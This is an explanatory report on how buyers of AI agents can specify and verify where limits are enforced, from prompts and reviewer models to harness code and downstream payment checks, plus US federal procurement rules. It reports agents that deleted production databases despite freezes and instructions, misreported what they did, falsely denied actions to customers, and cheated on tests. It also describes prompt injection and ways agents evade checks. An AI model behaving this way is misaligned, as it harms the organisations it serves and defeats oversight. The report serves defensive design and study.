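# Buying AI Agents: How Purchasers Specify and Verify Where Controls and Accountability Lie

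## Where inside an AI agent can a limit be enforced?

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps and acts through tools towards a goal. Besides answering in text, as a chatbot does, an agent can change a record, send a letter or make a payment, and the model chooses which of these to do as it works. Governments and companies now buy agents from outside suppliers, usually with limits on which files the agent may open, how much it may spend and when it must stop and ask a person. Ordinary program code enforces some of these limits, while others hold only if the model behaves as its training and instructions intend. The two kinds can look the same in daily use, but those that rely on the model's behaviour can fail when it makes a mistake or somebody deceives it.

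Suppose a public benefits agency buys an agent to handle claims. The agent reads each claimant's file, works out what the agency owes and pays it, but needs human approval to pay more than $500. The agency owes more than that in 5,000 cases a year, about 20 each working day. Whether the limit holds in those cases depends largely on where in the agent it is enforced.

### What an agent consists of

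The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. Version 1.5, of May 2026, lists eight components of an agent. The model does the reasoning. Plain-language instructions set out its role and what it must not do, and the standing instructions sent with every request are called the system prompt. Memory stores information from earlier steps or cases. The framework lists planning and reasoning as a separate component, although the model does this and not a separate piece of software. Tools connect the model to other systems. For example, one tool might look up a claimant's record and another might request a payment. Protocols are the shared formats for this communication. The Model Context Protocol links agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol links agents to one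 another. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) compares the first to the bus inside a computer and the second to the network between computers.

The remaining two components, controls and logs, are for safety. Controls restrict what the agent can do. IMDA names three kinds: access controls, which determine what systems and data the agent can reach; guardrails, which monitor and constrain its behaviour; and human approvals. Logs record the agent's actions, decisions and interactions.

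The harness is the program code around the model that passes it information, runs its tool calls and applies rules to them. A language model cannot move money by itself. Suppose the agency owes a claimant $740. The harness sends the model its instructions and the contents of the case file. The model returns a structured request, known as a tool call, which names the payment tool and gives a case number and an amount. The harness applies any permission rules it has and passes the request to the payment system. The result goes back to the model, which picks the next step. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu 2026), a report for the United Nations University, divides this arrangement into eight layers, one of which deals entirely with the conditions under which an action the model proposes may be carried out. A control can stop a payment if it acts between the tool call and the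 bank, but one that acts before the tool call can only make a bad request less likely.

Buyers should not rely too heavily on the word "harness", though. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it to cover instructions as well as guardrails. In its example, a harness might tell Claude to flag any expense over a hundred dollars, which could be a sentence in a prompt. A vendor who promises a $500 limit "in the harness" may therefore mean either code or a written instruction to the model.

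### Who supplies the parts

An agent usually comes from several companies. In IMDA's framework, the supply chain runs from model developers through platform providers to the system providers who build the agent, then to the deployer and its end users. Separate suppliers provide some of the tools. In the benefits example, one company trains the model, a second hosts it and offers a kit for building agents, and a third, the vendor, assembles the product and sells it. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent into use. One organisation can have more than one role. A company that trains a model may also sell finished agents, and an agency that built its own agent would be both system provider and deployer.

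The agency in the example has a contract only with the vendor, which probably did not make the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, found that nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. So a vendor can change its own harness when a customer complains, but it may have to wait for another company to change how the model behaves.

### Three kinds of control

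A code-enforced control is a limit that ordinary program code applies, giving the same decision for the same input whatever the model outputs. A model-dependent control holds only if a model behaves as intended. Examples include written instructions, trained behaviour, and a second model that reviews the first one's actions. A mixed control is a check in code that relies on a model's output.

IMDA's framework makes a similar distinction in different terms, but with two categories where these definitions have three: structural, rule-based controls, which work at system level through predefined logic, and model-based and prompt-layer controls. If an agent should not use a certain tool, IMDA advises blocking the tool or allowing read access only, rather than instructing the agent not to use it. If a task has a fixed order of steps, developers should build that order into the workflow.

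Structural controls correspond to code-enforced ones. Prompt-layer and model-based controls are both model-dependent. IMDA's scheme has no name for the mixed kind, and a buyer using it as a checklist could easily record a mixed control as rule-based, since the check runs in code. The label "guardrail" is no safer, because it can refer to a fixed rule or another model.

IMDA prefers deterministic limits, especially for higher-risk actions. Where a limit is less reliable, it advises more monitoring or human review. It allows an exception for risks that fixed rules capture badly, such as harmful content, where a model may be the most effective safeguard. A dollar limit is very easy to write as a fixed rule, so the exception does little to justify a vendor leaving the $500 limit to the model.

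Human approval doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Code can always hold a payment until an official releases it, but the official's decision is a judgement. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026), which compares coding agents, finds that static rules and technical isolation can be deterministic, while human review and model-based checks each add a decision that may vary. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, add that a reviewer who is given too much context under time pressure may end up approving requests without scrutiny. Even if the agency's limit is coded perfectly, it guarantees only that somebody approved each of the 5,000 payments, not that they read the file.

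### Four places for the $500 limit

An enforcement point is the component that can stop an action, together with the party that operates it. The agency's limit could be placed in any of four locations, one of which has no enforcement point.

| Where the limit sits | What can stop a $740 payment | Who operates it | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing outside the model | Vendor writes the prompt; a model developer supplies the model | Model-dependent |
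| Second model that reviews payments | The reviewer's verdict, if the harness acts on it | Usually the vendor, often with another company's model | Model-dependent |
| Vendor's harness | A rule in the vendor's code | Vendor | Code-enforced or mixed |
| Agency's payment service | A rule in the agency's code | Agency | Code-enforced, if the approval comes from the agency's own records |

A limit in the system prompt holds only if the instruction reaches the model intact in every case, the model applies it correctly to the amount in question, and nothing in the case file causes the model to disregard it. The last condition is hard to guarantee because a claimant's letter can contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. A prompt lowers the probability of a violation, as Kaptein and colleagues put it, but it cannot block an action the model has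 decided to take. *ActPlane* (2026) makes the same argument about the instruction files that software teams write for coding agents. A limit can also fail without an attack. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), an agent whose prompt set a limit of 30 iterations ran for 67.

A second model can review payments and catch the first one's errors. For the limit to hold, the reviewer must see the payment exactly as it will go out and judge it correctly, and the harness must wait for the verdict and apply it. A reviewer that reports on payments only after they leave is a monitor and can't stop them. The reviewer may also fail to respond, and IMDA recommends refusing by default when approval systems break down. A weakness of this arrangement is that both models may read the same misleading letter, and because three model families underlie most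 agents, they may well share blind spots. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) objects to such defences because handing the judgement to a model leaves enforcement probabilistic. That seems right, though a probabilistic second check can still be worth adding to a firm one.

The vendor's harness can enforce the limit with a rule in code that refuses any payment above $500 without an approval. For this to work, every route to a payment must pass through the rule, including routes open to subagents the main agent starts, and the vendor must not loosen the setting later. A harness can intercept every action without applying a fixed rule to each one. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, intercepts individual actions, but the decision at that point may come from a person, a fixed rule, a hook (a small program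 that runs at a set moment) or a classifier model. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent able to write and run code could in principle bypass checks that run inside its own process. The agency cannot easily inspect these controls, because, as Liu observes, the number of permission layers a harness applies to each tool call is among the features outsiders cannot see.

The fourth option is to enforce the limit in the agency's own payment service, outside the vendor's control. The service refuses any payment above $500 that lacks human approval, so even if the model malfunctions or is manipulated into repeatedly requesting $740, no unapproved payment goes through. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for applications built on language models, recommends this design, in which systems downstream of the model authorise actions and check every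 request. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition ranks excessive agency third among its ten risks.

A rule in the payment service can still fail if there is a way around it. If the vendor's software also holds a login for the agency's bank account, it can make payments that the rule never checks. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for human approvals in automated workflows, depends on "credential confinement", which means that the component that carries out an irreversible action must hold the credential for it, and the agent's process must not. Agents that operate an ordinary browser pose a related danger, because IMDA describes them as able to take any action a person could take there. Such an agent could approve its own payments if it could reach a supervisor's account.

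The rule itself can also be flawed. A service that checks each payment separately against a $500 limit will pass two payments of $370 on the same $740 claim. Kaptein and colleagues make the general point that many violations depend on a sequence of actions, while conventional access control checks each action without reference to earlier ones. The agency therefore has to decide whether the $500 limit applies to a payment, a case, or a claimant in a month, and the service has to keep the running total.

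IMDA's case studies include a working example of this arrangement. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, runs its monthly payroll through an agent. Before each run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that sets, among other things, a limit on the total bank transfer. Every agent action passes through a protected area of hardware, which checks it against the credential and blocks and logs anything the credential doesn't allow. Terminal 3 sells this kind of infrastructure and the account describes its own system, so it is better evidence that the design can work than of how well it performs.

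### When the model fills in the "approved" field

Even correctly written code can leave the model in control of a limit if the model supplies the value that the code checks. Suppose the model fills in three inputs to a payment tool: a case number, an amount, and a true-or-false field named "approved". The code refuses any payment above $500 unless "approved" is true. If a sentence in the claimant's letter leads the model to infer that a supervisor has already agreed, the model enters $740 and "true", and the code lets the payment through.

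The model also supplies the amount, which is mostly harmless. If it writes $400, the service pays $400, so a false figure does not get a larger payment past the check. "Approved" is different because it refers to an event elsewhere, and the check cannot verify that the event happened.

The remedy is to get the approval from a source the model cannot write to. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls against formally verified rules, treats each call as untrusted data. Before letting a call through, it takes the facts the rule needs from the authoritative database, so a model cannot satisfy the rule by asserting that a customer has agreed. A user's confirmation applies to one exact proposal and works once. At the agency, an official would approve a $740 payment on a particular case in the agency's own system, and the payment service would look up that record. The approval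 would not cover $7,400, or a second payment of $740. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that delegate work to other agents. At each handover, the control layer computes what the second agent may do, rather than accepting what the delegating agent declares.

Some mixed controls are designed more carefully than the "approved" field. An agency might keep its approvals as scanned letters, which code cannot easily read. For such documents, *Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority* (2026) describes dividing the work between a model and code. The model reports only what the document states, such as whether it records an approval and on what date, and people can check its reading against the page. Code then determines whether the approval is valid. In one of the paper's test domains, an approval is valid if it is dated within the 30 days before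 the request, and expired otherwise. The control is still mixed, because if the model misreads the date, the code will use the wrong one. An agency that can record approvals in a database can avoid this risk.

### Which component failed, and who must answer

When a $740 payment goes out without approval, people will ask where accountability lies, and they may mean either of two things.

Purchasers may want to know which component failed. Diagnosing the failure depends on logs, and IMDA recommends tracing each step of an agent's work partly for this purpose. Song proposes sorting every faulty run by what has to change as a result, which might be the software, a data source, the test scenarios or the written specification. In the "approved" case, the log would show that the model entered a false value and the vendor's code accepted it, so the code needs to be fixed.

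They may also want to know which party must answer for the payment to the claimant, an auditor or a legislature. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. On that view, the agency would have to explain the payment even though the faulty check was the vendor's. Their contract would determine what the agency could then recover from the vendor.

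How easily the agency can diagnose a failure depends largely on where the limit was placed. If the agency's own payment service released the money, the fault is in the agency's system and its staff can find it. If the limit was a sentence in the system prompt, the cause might be the vendor's wording, the developer's training of the model or the claimant's letter, none of which the agency controls. Enforcing the limit in-house gives the agency a firmer control, but the agency can then no longer blame a supplier when that control fails.

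### Where a buyer can settle the question

A public purchase usually begins with a solicitation, a document in which the buyer describes what it wants and how it will judge offers. The purchase is governed by a contract, whose clauses are binding terms such as a duty to keep logs or a right to inspect them. Before using the product, the buyer carries out acceptance testing to check that it does what the contract requires. Private companies follow much the same steps, often with less paperwork.

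The agency will rarely be able to tell from published information where an agent's limits are enforced. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries across 30 agents. Liu wants institutions to approve the model, the harness and the finished application separately, because approving a well-known model does not cover the code a vendor has wrapped around it.

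The agency will have to ask specifically for the placement it wants. A solicitation for an agent that "may not pay out more than $500 without human approval" lets a vendor offer any of the four placements. One that requires the agency's payment service to refuse such a payment, unless the agency's own records contain an official's approval for that case and amount, allows only the last of these. Acceptance testing with a single trial claim for $740 will not make up for loose wording, because a model that is only following its prompt will usually stop and request approval too.

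## How well does a limit hold in code, and how well in the model?

A limit that depends on a model can hold in nearly every case and still fail at least once over a year of work. Suppose the agency's agent has only a written instruction to get approval above $500, and it pays without approval in a fraction p of the cases where it should have stopped. If the cases are independent, the chance that the limit holds in all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1% and n at 5,000, that chance is about 99.3%.

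| Failure rate per case | Expected failures in 5,000 cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | Practically certain |
| 0.1% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.001% | 0.05 | 5% |

If the model fails in 0.1% of cases, the first unapproved payment has an even chance of happening within seven weeks. To keep the chance of any unapproved payment in a year to 5%, the model would have to fail only about once in 100,000 cases, which is the number the agency handles in twenty years.

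*Co-Sight Harness* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to the steps of a single long task. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, ten in a row succeed about 60% of the time. The paper offers this only as an intuition, because real steps affect one another.

Cases at a benefits agency are also linked, mostly by shared causes. Suppose the 0.1% average comes from a model update that goes wrong one year in ten and causes 1% of that year's cases to fail. The chance of any failure in a given year is then only about 10%, but a bad year brings about 50 unapproved payments. Failures can also be concentrated in one kind of case, such as claims paid in two parts. The chance of at least one failure is then no lower than the formula gives, and a test on ordinary claims will probably miss the problem.

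The formula is least useful when somebody wants the limit to fail. The agency can learn little about dishonest letters from a rate measured on honest ones, since an attacker looks for the rare input that works and can then use it again. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "99% is a failing grade" in security, referring to filters that detect 99% of attacks.

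### How code fails

Failures in code have a different pattern. If a programmer forgets that back payments go through a separate function, every back payment above $500 goes out unapproved. The agency would see no errors until the first such payment and then one every time, rather than five scattered across a year. This kind of bug can do more damage than an unreliable model, but a single test of the right kind will expose it, and the repair lasts until somebody changes the code.

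Misconfiguration can be harder to notice. Wang and colleagues at the telecoms company ZTE observed one of the company's document workflows for 30 days before redesigning it. They found that 7 of its 12 review-rule files were empty, so the workflow automatically passed whatever those files were supposed to check. From the outside, these automatic passes looked just like successful reviews.

A rule can also run exactly as written and still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system that applies logic rules to agents' tool use, warns that determinism does not guarantee correctness. It recommends tests that cover every rule, scenarios written by outsiders, and mutation tests, in which engineers deliberately alter the system to check whether the tests detect the change.

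### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported, from Lemkin's posts, that the project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system should change. The agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, the kind of instruction the benefits agency would be relying on. It still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

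The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. When he questioned it, it said that it had panicked. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence of what went wrong, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback, which was easier to check. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent should never have been able to delete production data from a development setting. The company responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving rollback and adding a planning-only mode. Separating the databases replaces an instruction to leave the live data alone with a barrier in code.

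The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates a similar loss to 24 April 2026. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, had set a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent deleted the company's production database and the backups, all hosted by Railway. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request, and that the agent afterwards listed the specific safety rules it had violated.

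Written rules failed here, as they had at Replit, and so did the limits in code. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that a deletion made through the company's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but the same deletion made through its programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to both routes. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, citing an interface that required no confirmation, a credential that gave the agent broad permissions, and backups stored on the same volume as the live data.

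### How often models break written rules

Incidents like these show that instructions can fail, but not how often. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) measures this in a simulated retail bank with a 40-section operations manual. Huyut ran four open-weight models through 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 episodes. The bank's tools carried out whatever the agent requested, so in four of the harnesses nothing prevented a forbidden request from taking effect. Huyut scored the episodes by applying fixed rules to the log of executed actions, and counted both violations and wrongful refusals as errors.

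The choice of harness made a large difference to some models. qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions, but only 82.1% when it had to search for the relevant part of the manual. That drop of 11.5 percentage points moved it from first to last among the four models. Another model varied by only 1.9 points. The difference in harness effects between models fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the pattern is only suggestive. It is still a good reason to distrust a vendor who offers test results for the same model in somebody else's harness.

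One of the bank's rules is much like the agency's. The agent could refund fees up to €50 per conversation to a personal customer, or €200 to a business, and had to escalate anything larger. Depending on the harness, the models got between 87% and 96% of these cases right. Many of the cases were deliberately set close to the limit, and the figures count wrongful refusals as errors, so they can't be used to predict the error rate on ordinary claims. The models were also of moderate size and ran with reasoning switched off, and stronger ones would probably do better. Even so, the models did not reliably follow a plain numerical limit in a written manual.

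The models did worse on rules that involved counting days. On the 14-day right to withdraw from a credit agreement, they were correct in only 67% to 71% of cases, whatever the harness. Huyut concludes that date windows and cumulative limits belong in code.

In 26% of the episodes with a violation, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. Typically it processed a late withdrawal and then, when the customer pleaded for an exception, replied that the deadline had passed. A supervisor who read only the transcript would have recorded a correct refusal. An agency that wants to know how often its limit fails should therefore count payments in the bank's records rather than rely on what the agent tells claimants.

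Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested what happens when an agent cannot meet its target honestly. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. The agent had to follow the specification, but its work would be accepted only if all the tests passed. In some of the 600 episodes they added pressure, such as a threat of shutdown, and in some they told the agent that a human auditor would review every change.

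Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. These three recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it in only 27% of episodes. Neither the pressure nor the mention of an auditor had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple testing, so the experiment does not firmly support the idea that pressure makes agents break rules. The conflict between the instructions seems to have mattered more. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence stating that the specification took priority, none of the seven models tested cheated in 280 further episodes.

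That is a striking result for such a simple fix, and a vendor should write its prompts so that the payment limit outranks any target for clearing cases. It does not show that the failure rate is zero, because a true rate of 1% would produce 280 clean episodes about 6% of the time. Asking a model how it would behave gives even weaker evidence. In a separate part of the study, GPT-5.6 Sol never endorsed a shortcut when given written dilemmas, yet it had the highest cheating rate of the five models on the actual tasks.

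### Models as gates

Vendors often use a second model to check risky actions before they run. This model can miss a bad action or stop a good one, and Beno (2026) measured both kinds of error in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*. A decision model returns a probability for each question it receives and writes no text. In Beno's design, it compares a proposed action with a list of rules, such as "permanently deletes data", and ordinary code uses the probabilities to decide whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user.

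Beno ran 22 such models, and two general ones for comparison, on a synthetic set of 2,643 actions, of which 1,108 were held back for the final test. When each rule was a one-sentence definition, the eight leading models detected 85% to 90% of hazards. They also interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions, because the small false-alarm rates of 23 rules add up. With examples and counterexamples added to the rules, seven models detected more than 98% of hazards, and for each of them between 0.5% and 1.3% of hazardous actions triggered no rule. One of the seven, Jev 1.14, interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. On scenarios written later, it detected 95.6% of hazards and interrupted 6.7% of harmless actions.

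Beno works for Agent Approve, whose product uses this kind of gate. Other language models wrote and labelled the test cases, and the study does not measure resistance to deliberate attack. With those reservations, its figures can be used to estimate how much a gate might help the agency. If the agent wrongly attempts an unapproved payment in 0.1% of cases, and the gate misses 0.5% to 1.3% of those attempts, the chance of at least one unapproved payment in a year falls from 99.3% to between 2% and 6%. At a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, the gate would also hold up about 240 legitimate payments a year, or roughly one each working day.

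This calculation multiplies two error rates, which is valid only if the agent and the gate go wrong on different cases, and they may not. In Huyut's experiment, the reviewer was a second copy of the agent's own model. It cut violations by a third, from 9.6% to 6.4%, without increasing wrongful refusals, but Beno's detection rates would suggest a much larger cut. It made no difference to violations of the 14-day rule, presumably because both copies miscounted the days in the same way. If a reviewer removed only a third of the agency's failures, the yearly chance of at least one failure would still be about 96%. A buyer should therefore ask which model does the reviewing and whether anyone has measured how often it catches that particular agent's errors.

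*CT0* (2026), which describes a security model, tests fixed code and model-based guards on the same 32 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, office, Slack and travel tasks while planted text tries to redirect them. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks in normal conditions, and 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. With the better of two model-based guards, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. With the other, 4 attacks succeeded and it completed only 13. A fixed pattern-matching rule stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, down from 42 without a guard. That lost work would matter to an agency whose claimants are waiting for their money. The trial used only two kinds of attack, so the rule's perfect score is weak evidence that it would stop unfamiliar ones.

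### What strict code costs

Some code-enforced limits require very few resources. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, describes a layer of ordinary software that sits above a coding agent's harness. It checks that the agent's configuration files match an approved version, applies permission levels, blocks listed commands, and makes the work go through fixed phases in order. Madatha tested it by planting small batches of violations, and each mechanism enforced its rule. These tests show that the code does what its author intended, but Madatha leaves for later research whether it improves anyone's work. The layer also relies on the agent to report which file and test belong to each requirement, so the software can only audit those links afterwards.

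A payment cap is easy to enforce in code, because the rule needs only an amount and an approval record, and it stops only the payments the agency wants stopped. Protecting an agent from instructions hidden in a claimant's letter is much harder, because the agent has to read the letter to do its job.

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this by separating the plan from the data. As Willison explains it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an account number. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where every value came from. Before a sensitive step, it applies a rule written in code, such as one that allows payments only to recipients from a trusted source. A hidden instruction can therefore corrupt a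 value, but it can't add a step to the plan, and the rule may still catch the bad value. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that writing and maintaining these rules is a burden on users.

It also leaves some work undone. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With the rules switched on, every attack in the completed runs failed, but the agent finished only 37.5% of its ordinary tasks. They report a similar loss for TypeGuard, a comparable system by other researchers. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), the agent proposes an action, and a separate executor carries it out only if it matches the exact request that the policy engine authorised. With an older model, gpt-4o-mini, this cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%, with a smaller drop in completed work.

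| System and test | Ordinary tasks completed without the controls | With the controls |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking tasks, GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | 67% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, banking tasks, MiMo-v2.5 (Garby and colleagues) | 71% | 37.5% |
| TypeGuard, Slack tasks (figures in Garby and colleagues) | 15 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| SecureClaw, AgentDojo, gpt-4o-mini (Ma and Schmid) | 70% | 61% |

Most of the lost tasks require the agent to act on something it has read. A user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file wants untrusted text to determine a payment, which a strict rule about sources forbids. Garby and colleagues let their agent, Randori, declare exceptions to this rule in its plan before it sees any outside data. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the banking tasks, and across three models only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs went wrong. They also found errors in how CaMeL's interpreter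 tracks data. Machine-checked proofs rule out that class of error in their own interpreter, but cannot show whether a particular exception was wise.

Other designs complete fewer tasks because the planning model cannot see enough. *Kaer* (2026), a system for teams of agents, gives its planner only standard failure messages so that nothing hostile can reach it. The planner then fails at some tasks because the messages omit details such as a location. The problem is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner had to write out every contingency before it saw anything. This took an average of 213 lines of code per task, compared with 52 on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models that could look at the screen as they worked.

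Human approval can recover part of the loss. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which limits what agents may delegate to one another, reports that strict enforcement lowered task completion with Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 13.9 percentage points, but by only 8.6 points when the experiment simulated a person who approved the actions that needed it. The benefits agency could use the same arrangement. Most payments go to an account already in its records, so a rule about trusted sources would not affect them. If a letter asks for payment to a new account, the rule would send the case to an official, who should probably look at it anyway.

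A checker can also catch a missing approval before the agent starts work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL with one that examines the whole plan first. It could reject any plan that reaches a payment without an approval step, and return the faulty path to the model for repair. Because the checker simplifies loops, it may also reject some safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values, such as whether a payment exceeds $500, still have to be checked while the program runs.

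### Whether a model should check a model

Engineers disagree about how much to rely on models to enforce limits. Madatha holds that one unpredictable component cannot be trusted to control another, and so builds every safeguard from ordinary code. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls policies that exist only as requests in a prompt "Pretty Please", and accepts them as guidance but not as enforcement. Willison also objects to defending AI systems with more AI.

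This argument is convincing about guarantees, but it goes too far if it means that model-based checks are useless. Two unreliable checks that fail on different cases are much better than one. Whether two checks do fail on different cases has to be measured, and Huyut's and Beno's results suggest that it varies a great deal.

Code cannot judge meaning, however. Suppose the agent confuses two claimants with similar names and pays $480 to the wrong one. The amount is under the limit, the case number is valid, and the account matches the file the agent opened. Code could catch some such mistakes, for instance by requiring the letter's reference number to match the file's. If the letter has no reference number, someone or something has to read it and work out who wrote it.

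*AgentTrust* (2026) argues for model-based judgement, but its developers tried to test rules fairly. They wrote a set of rules for cloud and software operations and tested it on unseen cases. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but did not improve in categories where harmful and harmless actions look the same and differ only in destination, scope or content. The developers had a stake in that outcome, but *MAS-Guard* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In one set of attacks on a team of agents, adding checks on meaning reduced the attack success rate from 28.7% to zero. The paper also finds that code checks are predictable and take little compute, and warns that checks on meaning sometimes block too much.

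Designers of strict code-based systems concede the point too. Ma and Schmid do not claim that an action their policy allows is the one the user wanted. In both attacks that succeeded against Randori, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a document specified, and the document was false. Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of any defence that checks only where data came from.

*Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, combines the two methods so that a model can only narrow what code already allows. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise a file and email the summary to Alice. Code allows the agent to read only that file and send one email, only to Alice's address. A model then sees only the two texts and judges whether the email faithfully summarises the file. If the model judges wrongly, the agent may send a bad summary, but only to Alice.

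The agency could divide the work in the same way. Its payment service would enforce the $500 limit and pay only to accounts on file, and a model would compare each payment with the letter it was based on. The model could hold a doubtful payment for an official but could not release one the code had refused. If the model wrongly passed the $480 payment, the agency would lose $480, as it would have without the check.

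## What do US federal buyers require?

US federal rules give an agency strong rights over its data and some rights to test an AI agent, but the main ones do not require a vendor to disclose whether a limit is enforced in code. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets policy for agencies through memoranda. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that the whole government can buy from, has written a clause that binds vendors directly. If the benefits agency is federal and orders its agent through a GSA contract, both the OMB policy and the GSA clause apply, but the agency still has to write the $500 limit into the order.

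### The White House memoranda

OMB issued two memoranda in April 2025. The first, M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. OMB presumes that AI used to decide claims for government benefits is high-impact. Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who run it and give affected people a way to appeal. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of serious harm.

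A payment service that refuses unapproved payments above $500 would be a good fail-safe. But M-25-21 does not specify how a fail-safe has to work, so an agency could probably meet the requirement with an instruction in the system prompt instead. Under the testing rule, an agency without access to the vendor's source code or model must test in other ways, such as by sending the system queries and observing its outputs. Such a test can show that the agent did not make an unapproved $740 payment, but not whether the the payment service or the prompt prevented it.

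The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying. Agencies must settle who owns data and intellectual property, avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, and stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. Contracts for high-impact systems must also provide for the practices in M-25-21. Agents count as AI under both memoranda, and neither has separate rules for them.

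M-26-04, issued in December 2025, applies to language models. It implements a July 2025 executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two "unbiased AI principles": truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, a vendor can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing, among other things, the model's system prompt. An agency that found the $500 limit in that prompt would know the instruction exists, but not whether any code enforces it. Because the disclosure is meant to reveal political slant, a vendor might well supply only the model developer's prompt, not the one for its own agent.

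Agencies have had trouble with AI purchases even without this question. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. In its January 2026 report, officials described difficulty getting technical expertise and negotiating rights to data and intellectual property. GAO also found that the four agencies did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, and recommended that they start. Thirteen selected cases cannot show how common these problems are. But the shortage of expertise is especially relevant here, because a right to inspect a vendor's harness is of little use to an agency that has nobody able to understand it.

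### From first draft to class deviation

GSA's clause is numbered 552.239-7001 in the agency's acquisition regulation, the GSAR. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and would have gone into every GSA solicitation and contract for AI capabilities. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* explains that the draft covered AI that contractors used in their own work as well as AI they supplied to the government. The draft also gave the government a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

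GSA intended to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of long-term contracts under which agencies place orders on terms already agreed. GSA updates the Schedule through numbered "refreshes". According to Federal Schedules' *GSA MAS Refresh 32*, industry objections kept the clause out of Refresh 31. It was also absent from Refresh 32 on June 4.

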